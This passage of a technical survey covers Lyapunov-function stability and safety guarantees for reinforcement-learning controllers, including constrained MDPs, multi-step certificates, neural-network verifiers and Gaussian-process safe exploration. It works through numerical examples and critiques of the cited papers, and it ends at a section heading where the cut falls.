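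A fallback whose actions depend only on the current state must succeed with probability 1 from every state to satisfy the theorem. The theorem is worded to allow failure with probability up to some ε below 1 from every state. But in a run that is going to fail, the chance of failure from the current state would have to approach 1, which the limit of ε rules out. A walking robot that can fall and not get up again does not meet the requirement of certain success.

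### A budget instead of a target

CALF and its wrapper don't prevent the system from passing through forbidden states on the way to the target. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) addresses constraints of this kind, and uses "Lyapunov" in a second sense. The setting is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each step has a constraint cost d(x), for example a count of collisions, in addition to the ordinary stage cost. The expected total constraint cost must stay within a budget.

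The method starts from a baseline policy that keeps within the budget. Let L(x) be the expected total constraint cost of this policy from state x. A new policy is permitted if, at every state,

d(x) + E[L(x')] ≤ L(x),

where E denotes the expected value over the next state. Adding this inequality up along a trajectory shows that the new policy's expected total constraint cost is at most L at the starting state, which is within the budget. If the baseline leaves part of the budget unused, the method adds a small extra cost to each step when computing L, which permits more policies.

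L turns a limit on whole trajectories into a check at each state, as a Lyapunov function does for convergence. L is also a value function, but for the constraint cost, so the argument gives no guarantee about a target unless that cost depends on the target.

In the running example with a wall at −1, let d be 1 at every state below −1 and 0 elsewhere, with a budget of zero. The halving policy never crosses the wall from a state at or above −1, so L is zero at all those states. From x = 4, the policy u = 0 also satisfies the inequality, because the state goes to 8, 16 and so on to infinity without crossing the wall. L is zero at states far from the target and does not fall, so it isn't a Lyapunov function in the original sense.

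The two senses agree if the constraint cost penalises distance from the target. With d = x², the halving policy has L = 4x²/3, and the inequality becomes |x'| ≤ ½|x|, so every permitted policy converges at least as fast as the halving policy. A larger budget permits slower policies but no unstable ones; with L = 10x², the state must still shrink by at least 5% per step.

Even when the budget holds exactly, it limits only an average. A policy that causes 100 collisions in one run out of 100 and none in the others meets a budget of one collision per run.

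In 2019, Chow and co-authors extended the method to continuous control. This version approximates the constraints linearly, so it keeps to the budget only approximately. Yaremenko and colleagues report that it works with proximal policy optimisation and another standard deep algorithm, and that its tests included real indoor robot navigation. They describe its guarantee as goal stabilisation, but that would follow only if the constraint cost penalised distance from the goal. If the cost counts collisions, a robot can satisfy the constraint by never leaving its starting point.

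## Can a trained value function be turned into a certificate afterwards?

Even if training didn't involve a Lyapunov function, we can certify a finished policy by finding a function that decreases along its trajectories and verifying the decrease. The critic is the obvious first candidate because training has already produced it. But it is approximate and usually discounted, so it may increase at some states even if the policy is stable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, by Kehan Long, Jorge Cortés and Nikolay Atanasov, adds a learned correction to the critic and requires a decrease only over several steps rather than at each one.

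### A decrease over several steps

Let x₁, …, x_M be the next M states after x. A generalised Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

(1/M) · [σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

at every state except the target. The weights σ are nonnegative, average at least 1, and may depend on x. For M = 1 and σ₁ = 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

In the running example, the policy u = −2.5x gives x' = −0.5x. Suppose the candidate V is x² for positive x and 9x² for negative x. From x = 1, the state moves to −0.5 and then 0.25, so V goes from 1 to 2.25 and then 0.0625. The ordinary condition fails because V rises at the first step. With M = 2 and weights 0.4 and 1.6, the generalised condition holds because the weighted average of the next two values is 0.5, which is less than 1. It also holds from x = −1, where the average is 0.5 and V is 9. Equal weights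 would fail at x = 1 because the average would be 1.16.

Because the weights average at least 1, at least one of the next M values of V must be lower than V(x). Repeating this from the lowest one gives a decreasing sequence of values at most M steps apart, and the usual Lyapunov argument shows that this sequence converges to zero. V may rise in between, but Long and colleagues assume that the policy and the dynamics limit how fast the state can move away from the target, so the excursions shrink along with the sequence.

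The state can now leave a level set temporarily. In the example, the set V ≤ 1 is the interval from −0.33 to 1, and the trajectory starting at 1 moves outside it to −0.5 before returning. If there were a wall at −0.4, the trajectory would pass through it, even though the level set contains no forbidden state. The level set still lies in the region of attraction, because every trajectory that leaves it returns within M steps and converges.

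If the weights are fixed and average exactly 1, an ordinary Lyapunov function is easy to recover. For the example, let W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x₁), where 0.8 is σ₂/2. Then

W(x₁) − W(x) = 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂) − V(x),

which is negative by the generalised condition. From x = 1, W falls from 2.8 to 2.3 to 0.175. For larger M, the coefficient of V(xᵢ) is the sum of the later weights, σᵢ₊₁ to σ_M, divided by M. Trajectories do stay inside the level sets of W, so a designer who also cares about walls can use those. The set W ≤ 1 runs from −0.33 to 0.60.

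The preprint by Long and colleagues proposes a different formula, but its derivation drops a positive term. Under that formula, the coefficient here would have to be below 0.2 instead of 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.19, W rises from 1.43 to 2.26 in the first step.

### The discount bound on the running example

Long and colleagues first apply the idea to discounted linear systems. The earlier linear matrix inequalities, which use the undiscounted solution 4.236x², prove stability of the running example for γ above 0.809. With M = 2 and weights 1.54 and 0.46, the reported bound falls to 0.623, and it approaches the exact threshold of 1/3 as M increases.

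The inequalities in the preprint do not establish these numbers. One matrix has the wrong sign, so making it larger loosens the test instead of tightening it. With weights 0.2 and 1.8, the inequalities as printed would prove stability for every γ above about 0.09, including γ = 0.2, where the optimal policy is unstable.

In this example, the discounted value function falls at every step for every γ above 1/3, so the one-step condition was not the main obstacle. The threshold is as high as 0.809 because the test uses so little information about that function. Even the simple test by Gaitsgory and colleagues, applied with the same 4.236, requires only 4.236 < 1/(1 − γ), which lowers the threshold to 0.764 with M = 1. A multi-step condition is more useful with several state variables, where V can rise temporarily under a stable policy.

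### Correcting a trained critic

For nonlinear systems, the candidate is

V(x) = |J(x) − J(0)| + |φ(x) − φ(0)| + 0.01‖x‖²,

where J is the trained critic and φ is a small neural network. Subtracting the values at the target makes V zero there, and the last term keeps it positive elsewhere. The absolute values also make it irrelevant whether J measures cost or reward.

A second network outputs the M weights for each state. Training runs the fixed policy for M steps from sampled states and penalises V wherever its weighted average over those steps exceeds 0.98V(x). This requires a simulator but no formula for the dynamics. The loss doesn't limit the size of φ, so a candidate that passes may depend little on the critic.

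Long and colleagues first tested a pendulum whose motor can supply only a fifth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so the pendulum has to swing back and forth to reach the top. They used M = 15 and policies from three methods: proximal policy optimisation, soft actor-critic and TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model. The second test used M = 20 and a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down. For this test they left out proximal policy optimisation, whose policy failed from some starting states.

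All 10,000 sampled pendulum states and all 1,000,000 sampled cart-pole states met the condition. The learned weights put 30–38% of the total weight on the last fifth of the horizon, compared with 20% under equal weights. So the candidates use the freedom to rise early, which suits a pendulum that must first swing away from the top.

### What the samples leave open

If 10,000 independent random states all satisfy the condition, the share of states that violate it is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. In the pendulum's two dimensions, the violations could still fill a box 1.7% as wide as the state space in each direction. A million samples lower this bound to 0.0003%, but the cart-pole has four dimensions, so the box could still be about 4% as wide in each.

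Even a small region where the condition fails can matter. Suppose the policy brings some trajectories to rest at the wrong angle, where the motor balances gravity. V can't fall at that state, so the condition fails there and close by. But V may fall all the way along the trajectories that lead to it, so a large set of starting states could end up there even though nearly every sampled state passes.

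Manganaris and colleagues distinguish falsification, which searches for a violating state, from verification, which proves that none exists. As statistical evidence, the M-step check has no obvious advantage over running the policy from 10,000 random states and counting how many reach the target. That simpler test would probably also find a trap with a large basin. A certificate is worth the effort when the check covers every state.

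The tests also exclude a ball around the target because learned policies often settle near the target instead of at it. The ball's radius is 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, which is large enough to exclude a motionless pole leaning by up to about 29 degrees.

The behavior inside the ball is then unknown. In the running example, a policy could do nothing within 0.05 of zero and halve the state everywhere else. The function x² then decreases from every state outside the ball, but a state that starts at 0.04 alternates between 0.04 and 0.08 forever. Even practical stability also requires a bound on how far a state that starts inside the ball can travel before the decrease condition applies again.

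### How a verifier covers every state

A neural-network verifier takes a box of states and computes bounds that are guaranteed to hold at every state inside it. If the bounds prove the condition, the box is finished. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and checks each part. This requires explicit formulas for the dynamics, the policy and V. Dynamics learned from data add their own uncertainty.

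For the halving policy with V = |x|, requiring V to fall by at least 10% per step means that 0.5|x| − 0.9|x| must not be positive. On the box from 0.5 to 1, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second is at least 0.45, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 0.05 on the difference. Because this bound is positive, the check is inconclusive. Splitting the box at 0.75 gives upper bounds of −0.075 and −0.175 on the two halves, so both pass.

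This simple method fails on any box that touches zero, however small, because the second term's lower bound is zero. Better verifiers bound the network's output by linear functions of the state instead of constants. On a box from 0 to c, |x| equals x, so the expression is −0.4x and the box passes. If the box extends to both sides of zero, the kink in |x| loosens the linear bounds.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, modified the verifier α,β-CROWN to favour splits at the target. The verifier has to prove that, at every state x in a chosen box B, either V(x) is at least some level ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in B. The states in B with V below ρ are then a certified part of the region of attraction. After training, bisection finds the largest ρ for which the verifier can prove this condition.

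Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout B, then certified only the largest level set of V that did not reach B's edge. Yang and colleagues show that this can leave out states that converge, using the two-variable system x' = x + 0.1u with the policy u = −x, V = ‖x‖² and a square B of side 2. Every trajectory that starts in the square stays in it and converges, but the earlier methods certify only a circle of area 3.14, while Yang et al.'s condition certifies the whole square.

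The new condition also makes training easier because states outside the certified region no longer have to satisfy the decrease condition. Training uses a low-compute gradient search to look for states that violate the condition and adds them to the data. The verifier runs only after training, whereas earlier methods with formal guarantees repeatedly called a compute-intensive solver.

### Verifying the multi-step condition

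Long and colleagues extend this procedure to M steps and train the policy and V together. The verifier must prove that the weighted average falls and that all M future states stay in B. The table gives the volumes of the certified regions from the preprint.

| System | State variables | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
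| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubles, while the quadrotor's grows by 10%, which is less than 2% in each of its six dimensions. Verifying the pendulum takes 39.2 seconds instead of 11.7, and verifying the quadrotor takes more than 5,600 seconds at M = 3.

Each extra step adds another copy of the policy and the dynamics to the expression the verifier must bound. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2024) identifies the same copying as a reason verifiers struggle with requirements that extend over time. To limit the difficulty, Long and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, choosing them by grid search. For the pendulum at M = 2, the weights were 0.4 and 1.6, as in the lopsided example above. Because the weights are fixed, the ordinary Lyapunov function W is also available for these systems.

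None of these proofs certifies a trained critic, because the joint training uses a new small network as V for the pendulum and a quadratic function for the other two systems. This pendulum is also much easier to control than the one in the sampling test. Its motor can supply about eight times the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so it can lift the pendulum without swinging it first. The weak-motor pendulum, with a trained critic and M = 15, was checked only by sampling. The proofs also apply to a simulation that advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, not to the continuous equations of motion.

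### Certificates trained from scratch

If V doesn't have to start from a critic, better training can also enlarge the certified region, and so far it has done so more than a longer horizon has. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) keeps the one-step condition but splits the state space into boxes during training, as the verifier does. It compares its results with those of Yang and colleagues.

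| System | Yang and colleagues: volume | Time | Certified training: volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 187.20 | 25 s | 457.9 | 2.2 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 3.29 | 1.1 h | 54.39 | 49 s |
| Quadrotor, state estimated from sensors | 0.0000000067 | 8.9 h | 0.0000011 | 0.8 h |

The times for certified training apply when the verifier reuses the boxes from training. Without those boxes, verification takes 144 seconds for the ordinary quadrotor and more than 12 hours for the sensor-based one.

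Volumes from different papers are not directly comparable. Long and colleagues list 103.26 for a quadrotor with the one-step condition, far above both figures here, but the papers give different ranges for the quadrotor's state. The effect of M is clear only within their own table.

In the last row, the controller receives sensor readings instead of the full state, and a second network, the observer, estimates the rest. The certificate has to include the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. Yang and colleagues were the first to prove stability for a neural controller and observer of this kind, but the certified region for the quadrotor is so small that the proof has little practical use.

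*Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) uses a Zubov function, which is closely related to a value function. It equals 1 − e^(−V), where V is the policy's total undiscounted cost. It is below 1 where V is finite and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, where V goes to infinity, so an exact Zubov function describes the whole region. The first stage trains the controller and an approximate Zubov function together, using trajectories to expand the training region. The second stage repeatedly searches for states that violate the certificate's conditions and retrains until the verifier accepts the result. The paper reports larger regions than earlier methods on all its benchmarks, which are in continuous time.

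The verified systems remain small. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) still uses the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, with two state variables each. It first certifies the training region and then adds rings around it, extending the pendulum's range from 12 to as much as 30 in each variable. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tests its method on six simulated systems and allows for disturbances. It bounds the network's second and third derivatives, which gives tighter results per box, but the computation still grows rapidly with the number of state variables, and a humanoid robot has dozens.

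Part of this difficulty is inherent to the problem. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that verifying a piecewise-affine neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A violating state is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can rule out violations in polynomial time for every network. ReLU networks, whose units output either zero or their input, divide the state space into polyhedra and are affine on each. The paper's verifier lists these polyhedra more than 150 times faster than competing tools and checks them one by one, so it can handle some previously intractable systems.

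Giving up proof makes it possible to check far larger systems. In a ten-minute test in *SCORE* (2026), neural Lyapunov functions combined with a general-purpose logic solver handled at most two state variables, while the paper's own method handled 500. That method searches for the worst violation by random exploration and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to estimate how bad an unseen violation could be. The 500-variable system was linear, though, so its eigenvalues determine its stability directly.

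## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics are learned from data?

A verifier needs a formula for the next state. If part of the dynamics is unknown, a designer can estimate it from measurements, put error bars on the estimate, and require the Lyapunov function to fall for every system within the error bars. The certificate then holds for the real system if that system lies within the error bars. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea in a learning algorithm that repeatedly improves a policy, enlarges the certified region and gathers data. Its Lyapunov candidates come from approximate dynamic programming.

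### A known model plus an unknown error

They write the dynamics as x' = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a prior model, usually from physics, and g is the error in h. Each measurement gives the next state plus noise. They also assume that learning starts with a policy that makes the target asymptotically stable from some small set of states. A controller designed for h may be enough, because prior models are often accurate near the target.

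Suppose the designer of the running example believes that x' = 1.5x + u, so that g = 0.5x. The optimal policy for this belief is u = −1.087x. It would shrink the state by 59% per step if h were right. It shrinks the real state by only 9% per step, but that is enough for it to qualify as an initial policy. If the designer believed that x' = 1.4x + u, the optimal policy would be u = −0.986x, and the real state would grow.

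The learned part of the model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(z, z') sets how strongly the values of g at two state–action pairs z and z' are correlated. After n measurements with noise variance s², the estimate of g at a pair z has

mean = k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y,

variance = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z),

where y lists the measured deviations from h, K holds the kernel values between the measured pairs, and k(z) holds those between the measured pairs and z. Take k(z, z) = 1, s² = 0.01 and a single measurement. At the measured pair, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1. At a pair whose kernel value with it is 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 0.87, and the mean moves by about half the measured deviation.

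### Calibration and continuity

Let μ(x, u) be the predicted next state, h plus the estimated error, and let σ(x, u) be its standard deviation. Berkenkamp and colleagues call the model well-calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ βσ(x, u)

at every state, for every action and after every number of measurements. A single probability has to cover all of these cases at once because the algorithm uses the model to decide where to go next. A bound for one state chosen in advance would not be enough.

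For a Gaussian process, the inequality holds with

β = B + 4s√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

B is an upper bound on the norm of g in the function space that the kernel defines. This norm measures how irregular g is. I is the largest amount of information that n measurements could give about g. For B = 1, s = 0.1 and I = 10, β is 2.5 at δ = 0.05 and 2.7 at δ = 0.001. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore adds only about 0.2 to β, while doubling B adds 1. The designer has to supply B, and none of the guarantees below apply if the norm of the true g exceeds it.

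The second assumption is that the dynamics, the policy and V are Lipschitz continuous, meaning their outputs change by at most a known multiple of the change in their inputs. In a discontinuous system, data from one state would not limit what could happen at nearby states.

### Checking V on a grid

The calibrated model gives an upper bound on V at the next state:

V̄(x, u) = V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u),

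where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V. The theoretical version of the algorithm keeps the lowest bound found in any round, so a later estimate can't withdraw an earlier certificate.

If V̄(x, π(x)) < V(x) at every state of a level set, the decrease condition holds there for the real system. To avoid checking infinitely many states, Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of some grid point. At the grid points they require the stricter inequality

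V̄(x, π(x)) < V(x) − Λτ, with Λ = L_V L_f(1 + L_π) + L_V.

The margin Λτ accounts for the states between grid points. Moving by τ from a grid point changes the action by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together move by at most (1 + L_π)τ. The next state then moves by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the value of V there changes by at most L_V L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The last term in Λ accounts for the change in V(x) itself.

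Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that if every grid point in the level set V ≤ c passes, the whole level set lies inside the true region of attraction. The error bars are calibrated to be right in all rounds together with this probability, even though the policy changes from round to round. If they are right, every trajectory that starts in a certified set converges.

In the running example with the halving policy and V = |x|, the constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 2 and L_π = 1.5, so Λ = 6. Suppose the model's mean is exactly right and its error bar βσ equals b everywhere. A grid point x then passes if 0.5|x| + b < |x| − 6τ, or equivalently if |x| > 2b + 12τ.

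| Error bar b | Grid distance τ | Grid points from −1 to 1 | Check passes at distances above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.212 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.032 |

More data reduces b, and more computation reduces τ. Reaching τ = 0.01 with four state variables over the same range requires about 26 billion grid points.

The check always fails close to the target, however much data is collected. V goes to zero there, so V(x) − Λτ is negative, while V̄ bounds a quantity that can't be negative. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by counting the initial policy's actions in its small safe set as certified from the start. This covers only the initial policy, and an updated policy may act differently near the target. A simple repair is to run the updated policy until the state enters the initial safe set and then switch permanently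 to the initial policy. The grid check then has to succeed only outside that set.

### Trying actions safely

To learn about g, the system has to try actions that the current policy would not choose. Such an action is safe, even if it does not lower V, as long as V̄(x, u) ≤ c, because the next state is then still in the certified level set and the current policy can bring the system back.

Suppose the set |x| ≤ 1 is certified in the running example, with b = 0.1. At x = 0.5, any action between −1.9 and −0.1 keeps the next state in the set, but V is certain to fall only for actions between −1.4 and −0.6. The algorithm picks the safe state–action pair with the widest error bar, because a measurement there is the most informative. It must also get the system to that state, and Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that some states in the region may be unreachable.

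A further theorem compares this strategy with an oracle that uses the same grid, Lipschitz constants and starting set but knows V at the next state to within ε wherever it can safely go. After enough measurements, the algorithm can safely explore every pair that the oracle can. The proof requires

n/(β²I) ≥ C·q·N·L_V²/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/s²),

where q is the number of state variables and N is the number of pairs that could ever become safe. (The theorem in the main text has L_V² in the denominator, but the proof puts it in the numerator, which makes sense because a steeper V magnifies model errors.) With q = L_V = 1, ε = 0.1, 10,000 pairs and the earlier values of β, I and s, this comes to about 108 million measurements, even if β and I stay fixed as data accumulate. So the theorem establishes that safe exploration eventually succeeds, but it is no guide to how much data a real system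 needs.

### The algorithm

The idealised method is intractable because it searches all allowed policies for the one with the largest certified level set. The practical version works as follows.

1. It starts with the initial policy and a Gaussian process whose mean is the prior model.
2. It updates the policy by gradient descent on the sum, over grid points, of

   r(x, π(x)) + γJ(μ(x, π(x))) + λ[V̄(x, π(x)) − V(x) + Λτ],

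   where J is the discounted cost of the policy under the model's mean.
3. It finds the largest c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes the check.
4. It collects the pairs (x, u) for which V(x) ≤ c and V̄(x, u) ≤ c.
5. It selects the most uncertain of these pairs, drives the system there with the current policy as a backup, and applies the action.
6. It adds the measured next state to the Gaussian process and returns to step 2.

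Safety depends on the check in step 3, because the penalty in step 2 makes the policy more likely to pass but doesn't guarantee it. If an update shrinks the certified region, the designer can go back to the previous policy.

The penalty also changes policies that would pass anyway, because Berkenkamp and colleagues fix λ at 1. In the running example with a perfect model, γ = 1 and V = J, repeated updates converge to a policy that shrinks the state to 0.204 of its size per step, instead of the optimal 0.382. This policy's cost is 4.41x², about 4% above the optimum, but V falls faster, which leaves more room for model error.

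### The pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated inverted pendulum whose torque was too limited to stop it falling once it leaned too far. The prior model was linear, used too low a mass and left out friction. The optimal policy for this model was therefore too weak, as in the 1.5x + u example, and stabilised only a small region.

The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. The cost J was a piecewise-linear function on a triangulation of the state space. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger than the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new policy controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning. The evidence consists of plots from one simulated system, with no failure rate over repeated runs.

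### How the experiment differs from the theory

The theorems assume a given, fixed Lyapunov function. In the experiment, V is J, the value function of the current policy under the model's mean, so it changes whenever the policy or the model does. The grid check is still valid in each round because it works for any V with a known Lipschitz constant. But the exploration theorem relies on certified sets that only grow, and a new V can have differently shaped level sets that leave out states certified earlier. If the system is in such a state when the policy is due to change, the new certificate doesn't cover it, so the old policy has to keep running until the state enters the new set.

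To justify using a value function, the paper offers one line:

V(x) = r(x, π(x)) + V(x') ≤ V(x').

The inequality is reversed, since a positive stage cost makes V(x) larger than V(x'). Even with the sign corrected, it applies only without discounting. J is discounted, so it decreases only where the stage cost exceeds (1 − γ)J. J also describes the model's mean, not the real pendulum. None of these errors can produce a false certificate, because step 3 tests the decrease directly. A poor candidate fails the test at more grid points, which shrinks the certified region.

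The confidence multiplier is a more serious departure from the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical β too conservative and fixed it at 2, which they say gives high probability at each state separately rather than at all states jointly. The theorem's 1 − δ guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this run. For a Gaussian error in one output, two standard deviations cover the true value at a given state about 95% of the time. If the errors in ten parts of the state space were independent, the chance of covering all ten would be only about 63%. The true risk may be much smaller, because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated and many grid points pass by a wide margin.

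### A learned policy that is almost optimal

Many reinforcement learning methods have no calibrated model to check against. For these methods, *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examines what follows if the learned policy is close to optimal. The reward at each step is R − xᵀQx, where R is a constant. Subtracting the optimal value from R/(1 − γ) leaves the discounted sum of xᵀQx, which serves as the Lyapunov function.

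They assume that this function is at most a‖x‖² for every γ, with the same constant a. If q is the smallest eigenvalue of Q, the optimal policy is exponentially stable for

γ > a/(a + q).

They note that a penalty on actions would not affect the result. With the running example's usual cost, u = −2x gives a = 5, so the threshold is 5/6, slightly stricter than the 0.8 obtained earlier from the same information.

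If a neural policy is within some small ε of the optimal policy at every state, the theorem guarantees only practical stability, because the policy's error may not be zero at the target.

Quartz and colleagues therefore correct the policy near the target. While soft actor-critic trains, they record steps close to the target and fit a linear model to them, first with zero action to estimate A and then with nonzero actions to estimate B. The Riccati equation for this model gives a linear-quadratic gain. An extra term in the actor's loss pulls the policy's slope at the target towards that gain. After training, they subtract the policy's output at the target to make the target an equilibrium.

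They prove in their final theorem that this procedure converges to an asymptotically stabilising policy if the gain estimate becomes arbitrarily accurate and soft actor-critic gets arbitrarily close to the optimal policy. The second assumption is most of what one would have to prove to get a learning guarantee, and they describe convergence with neural networks as an open problem.

The proof also has a gap. The policy must bring every state into the neighbourhood where the linear approximation is reliable, but a better approximation could curve more sharply and so have a smaller neighbourhood. A common bound on the curvature of all the policies would close the gap. The proof also requires eigenvalues with negative real parts, which is the condition for continuous time. In discrete time their absolute values must be below 1, which the linear-quadratic gain ensures.

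Quartz and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, a cart-pole and two quadrotor models. With its exploration noise switched off, ordinary soft actor-critic reached a small neighbourhood of the target on every task and stayed there, which is consistent with the practical-stability theorem. Only the corrected policies settled at the target itself. The researchers formally verified the pendulum's stability using its known equations and a quadratic function derived from the linearised equations, without using the learned value function.

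### Learning a local model while running

In *Incremental Policy Iteration for Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Performance Guarantees*, Meng, Wang and Zhao (2025) return to approximate dynamic programming with an identified model. Their method fits a linear relation between the latest changes in state and action and the next change in state, rather than learning the dynamics everywhere. It updates this relation at every step by recursive least squares, and policy iteration uses the relation to predict the next state.

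The iteration can start from a policy that does not stabilise the system if γ is small enough for that policy to have a finite cost, but γ must also be large enough for the usual stability argument. In the running example, the policy u = −0.9x makes the state grow by 10% per step and has a finite cost for γ below 0.826. The bound of 5x² on the optimal cost requires γ above 0.8, so γ = 0.81 satisfies both. For u = −0.8x, the cost is finite only for γ below 0.694, and no γ works. (One proposition in the paper puts a bound on the initial policy's cost in place of the optimal cost. That stronger condition would force the initial policy to be stabilising already.)

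Under the theorem, a policy produced by enough iterations makes the state converge to any chosen neighbourhood of the target. This can't hold for the real system if the model has a lasting error. For example, the faulty motor in x' = 0.5x + 0.1 keeps the state at 0.2 however many iterations produced the policy. The last step of the proof bounds the trajectories of the identified model. The neighbourhood that the real system converges to should also depend on the model error.

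Their bound on how much the model error changes the optimal cost has a related problem. It assumes that a one-step error of ε shifts every later state by at most ε, but errors accumulate. Suppose the real system is x' = 0.9x, the model predicts 0.9x + ε, and the stage cost is |x|. At γ = 0.7, the real and predicted costs from x = 0 differ by 6.3ε, but the bound is 2.3ε.

The simulation results are more encouraging. Meng and colleagues trained on one system with two state variables, starting from an unstable policy, and then ran the controller on a second system where the input had a fifth of the effect and disturbances acted at every step. Their controller kept the state close to the target, while a conventional method that had trained a neural model on the first system lost stability on the second.

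### Carrying a certificate over to the real system

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, do include the model error in the final inequality. Let U be the optimal value function of the real system and Û the one computed from a learned model. Suppose that Û falls by at least d(x) per step according to the model. On the real system, U then changes by at most

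−d(x) + Δ_f + 2Δ_U.

Δ_U, the largest difference between the two value functions, counts twice because the step compares values at two states. Δ_f is the largest change in U caused by predicting the wrong next state. U therefore decreases wherever d(x) exceeds the total error. If the errors shrink fast enough near the target that U still decreases at every other state, the system converges to the target itself.

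The state in their theory is a probability distribution, which makes exact convergence possible for noisy systems. For example, with noise of variance s² at every step, the halving policy never brings the system to rest, but the variance of its state converges. However, their controller receives only the distribution and applies the same action to every state in it. In the running example, such a controller can move the mean but can't reduce the variance v, which follows v' = 4v + s² and grows without limit. The system would first need an ordinary feedback loop to keep the variance bounded.

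The theorem covers a policy held fixed after learning. Shen and colleagues say that stability during policy updates and exploration needs separate analysis. They evaluate the certificate for a linear system with one state variable, but not for the policies they trained on a simulated running robot.

In control theory, *input-to-state stability* is a guarantee in which the final distance from the target depends on the size of a disturbance. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the optimal value function to prove it, treating model mismatch and the learned policy's errors as disturbances. In the running example, a disturbance of at most d leaves the optimally controlled state within 1.62d of zero in the long run. The guarantee requires bounds on the mismatch and the policy's error, which a designer has to obtain separately.

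Another approach discards the value function and trains a new certificate. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first identifies the dynamics from recorded data, then trains a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together and verifies them formally. All the data are recorded before the controller runs, so the method avoids the problem of safe exploration.

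### Guarantees about constraints

Most recent work on learning during operation guarantees that the system stays within its constraints, but not that it converges. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) uses the same split into a prior model and an unknown error, and assumes a controller that keeps the system safe once it enters a given safe set. At every step, the method plans two trajectories that begin with the same action. One aims for low cost, and for any dynamics within the error bars, the other returns to the safe set without breaking a constraint.

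*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) describes dividing a single risk budget among the steps, so that the separate risks add up to at most δ. The probability of ever violating a constraint is then at most δ, however long the system runs. For example, allowing a risk of δ/2 at the first step, δ/4 at the second and so on would cover an unlimited run. This guarantee is much stronger than a fixed limit on the risk at each step. A system with a 1% risk per step, independent from step to step, would get through 100 steps without a violation only 37% of the time.

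These methods generally rely on a safe controller and calibrated error bars. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets a learning agent act as long as a backup controller can still bring every predicted state into an invariant set within a fixed number of steps. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) combines a cautious initial policy, which may come from offline data or a simulator, with a model that is calibrated in every round. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds a performance guarantee. The policy it returns satisfies the constraints, ends in the safe set, and has a bounded loss compared with the optimum.

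*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the error bars with complete dynamics functions sampled from the Gaussian process, and enforces the constraints on all of them. With enough samples, at least one is close to the real dynamics everywhere, so the constraints hold for the real system with high probability. The number of samples required can be very large. If each sample has a probability of e⁻¹⁰ of being close enough, 95% confidence takes about 66,000 samples.

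Like the 2017 method, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) intersects the confidence intervals from successive rounds and uses a Lipschitz constant to extend safety from known states to their neighbours. Its safety condition is a lower limit on a function g(s) at every visited state.

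## Where does the guarantee from a learned model fail?

If the real system lies outside the learned model's error bars, every step of the Lyapunov check can succeed while the system diverges.

### One wrong coefficient

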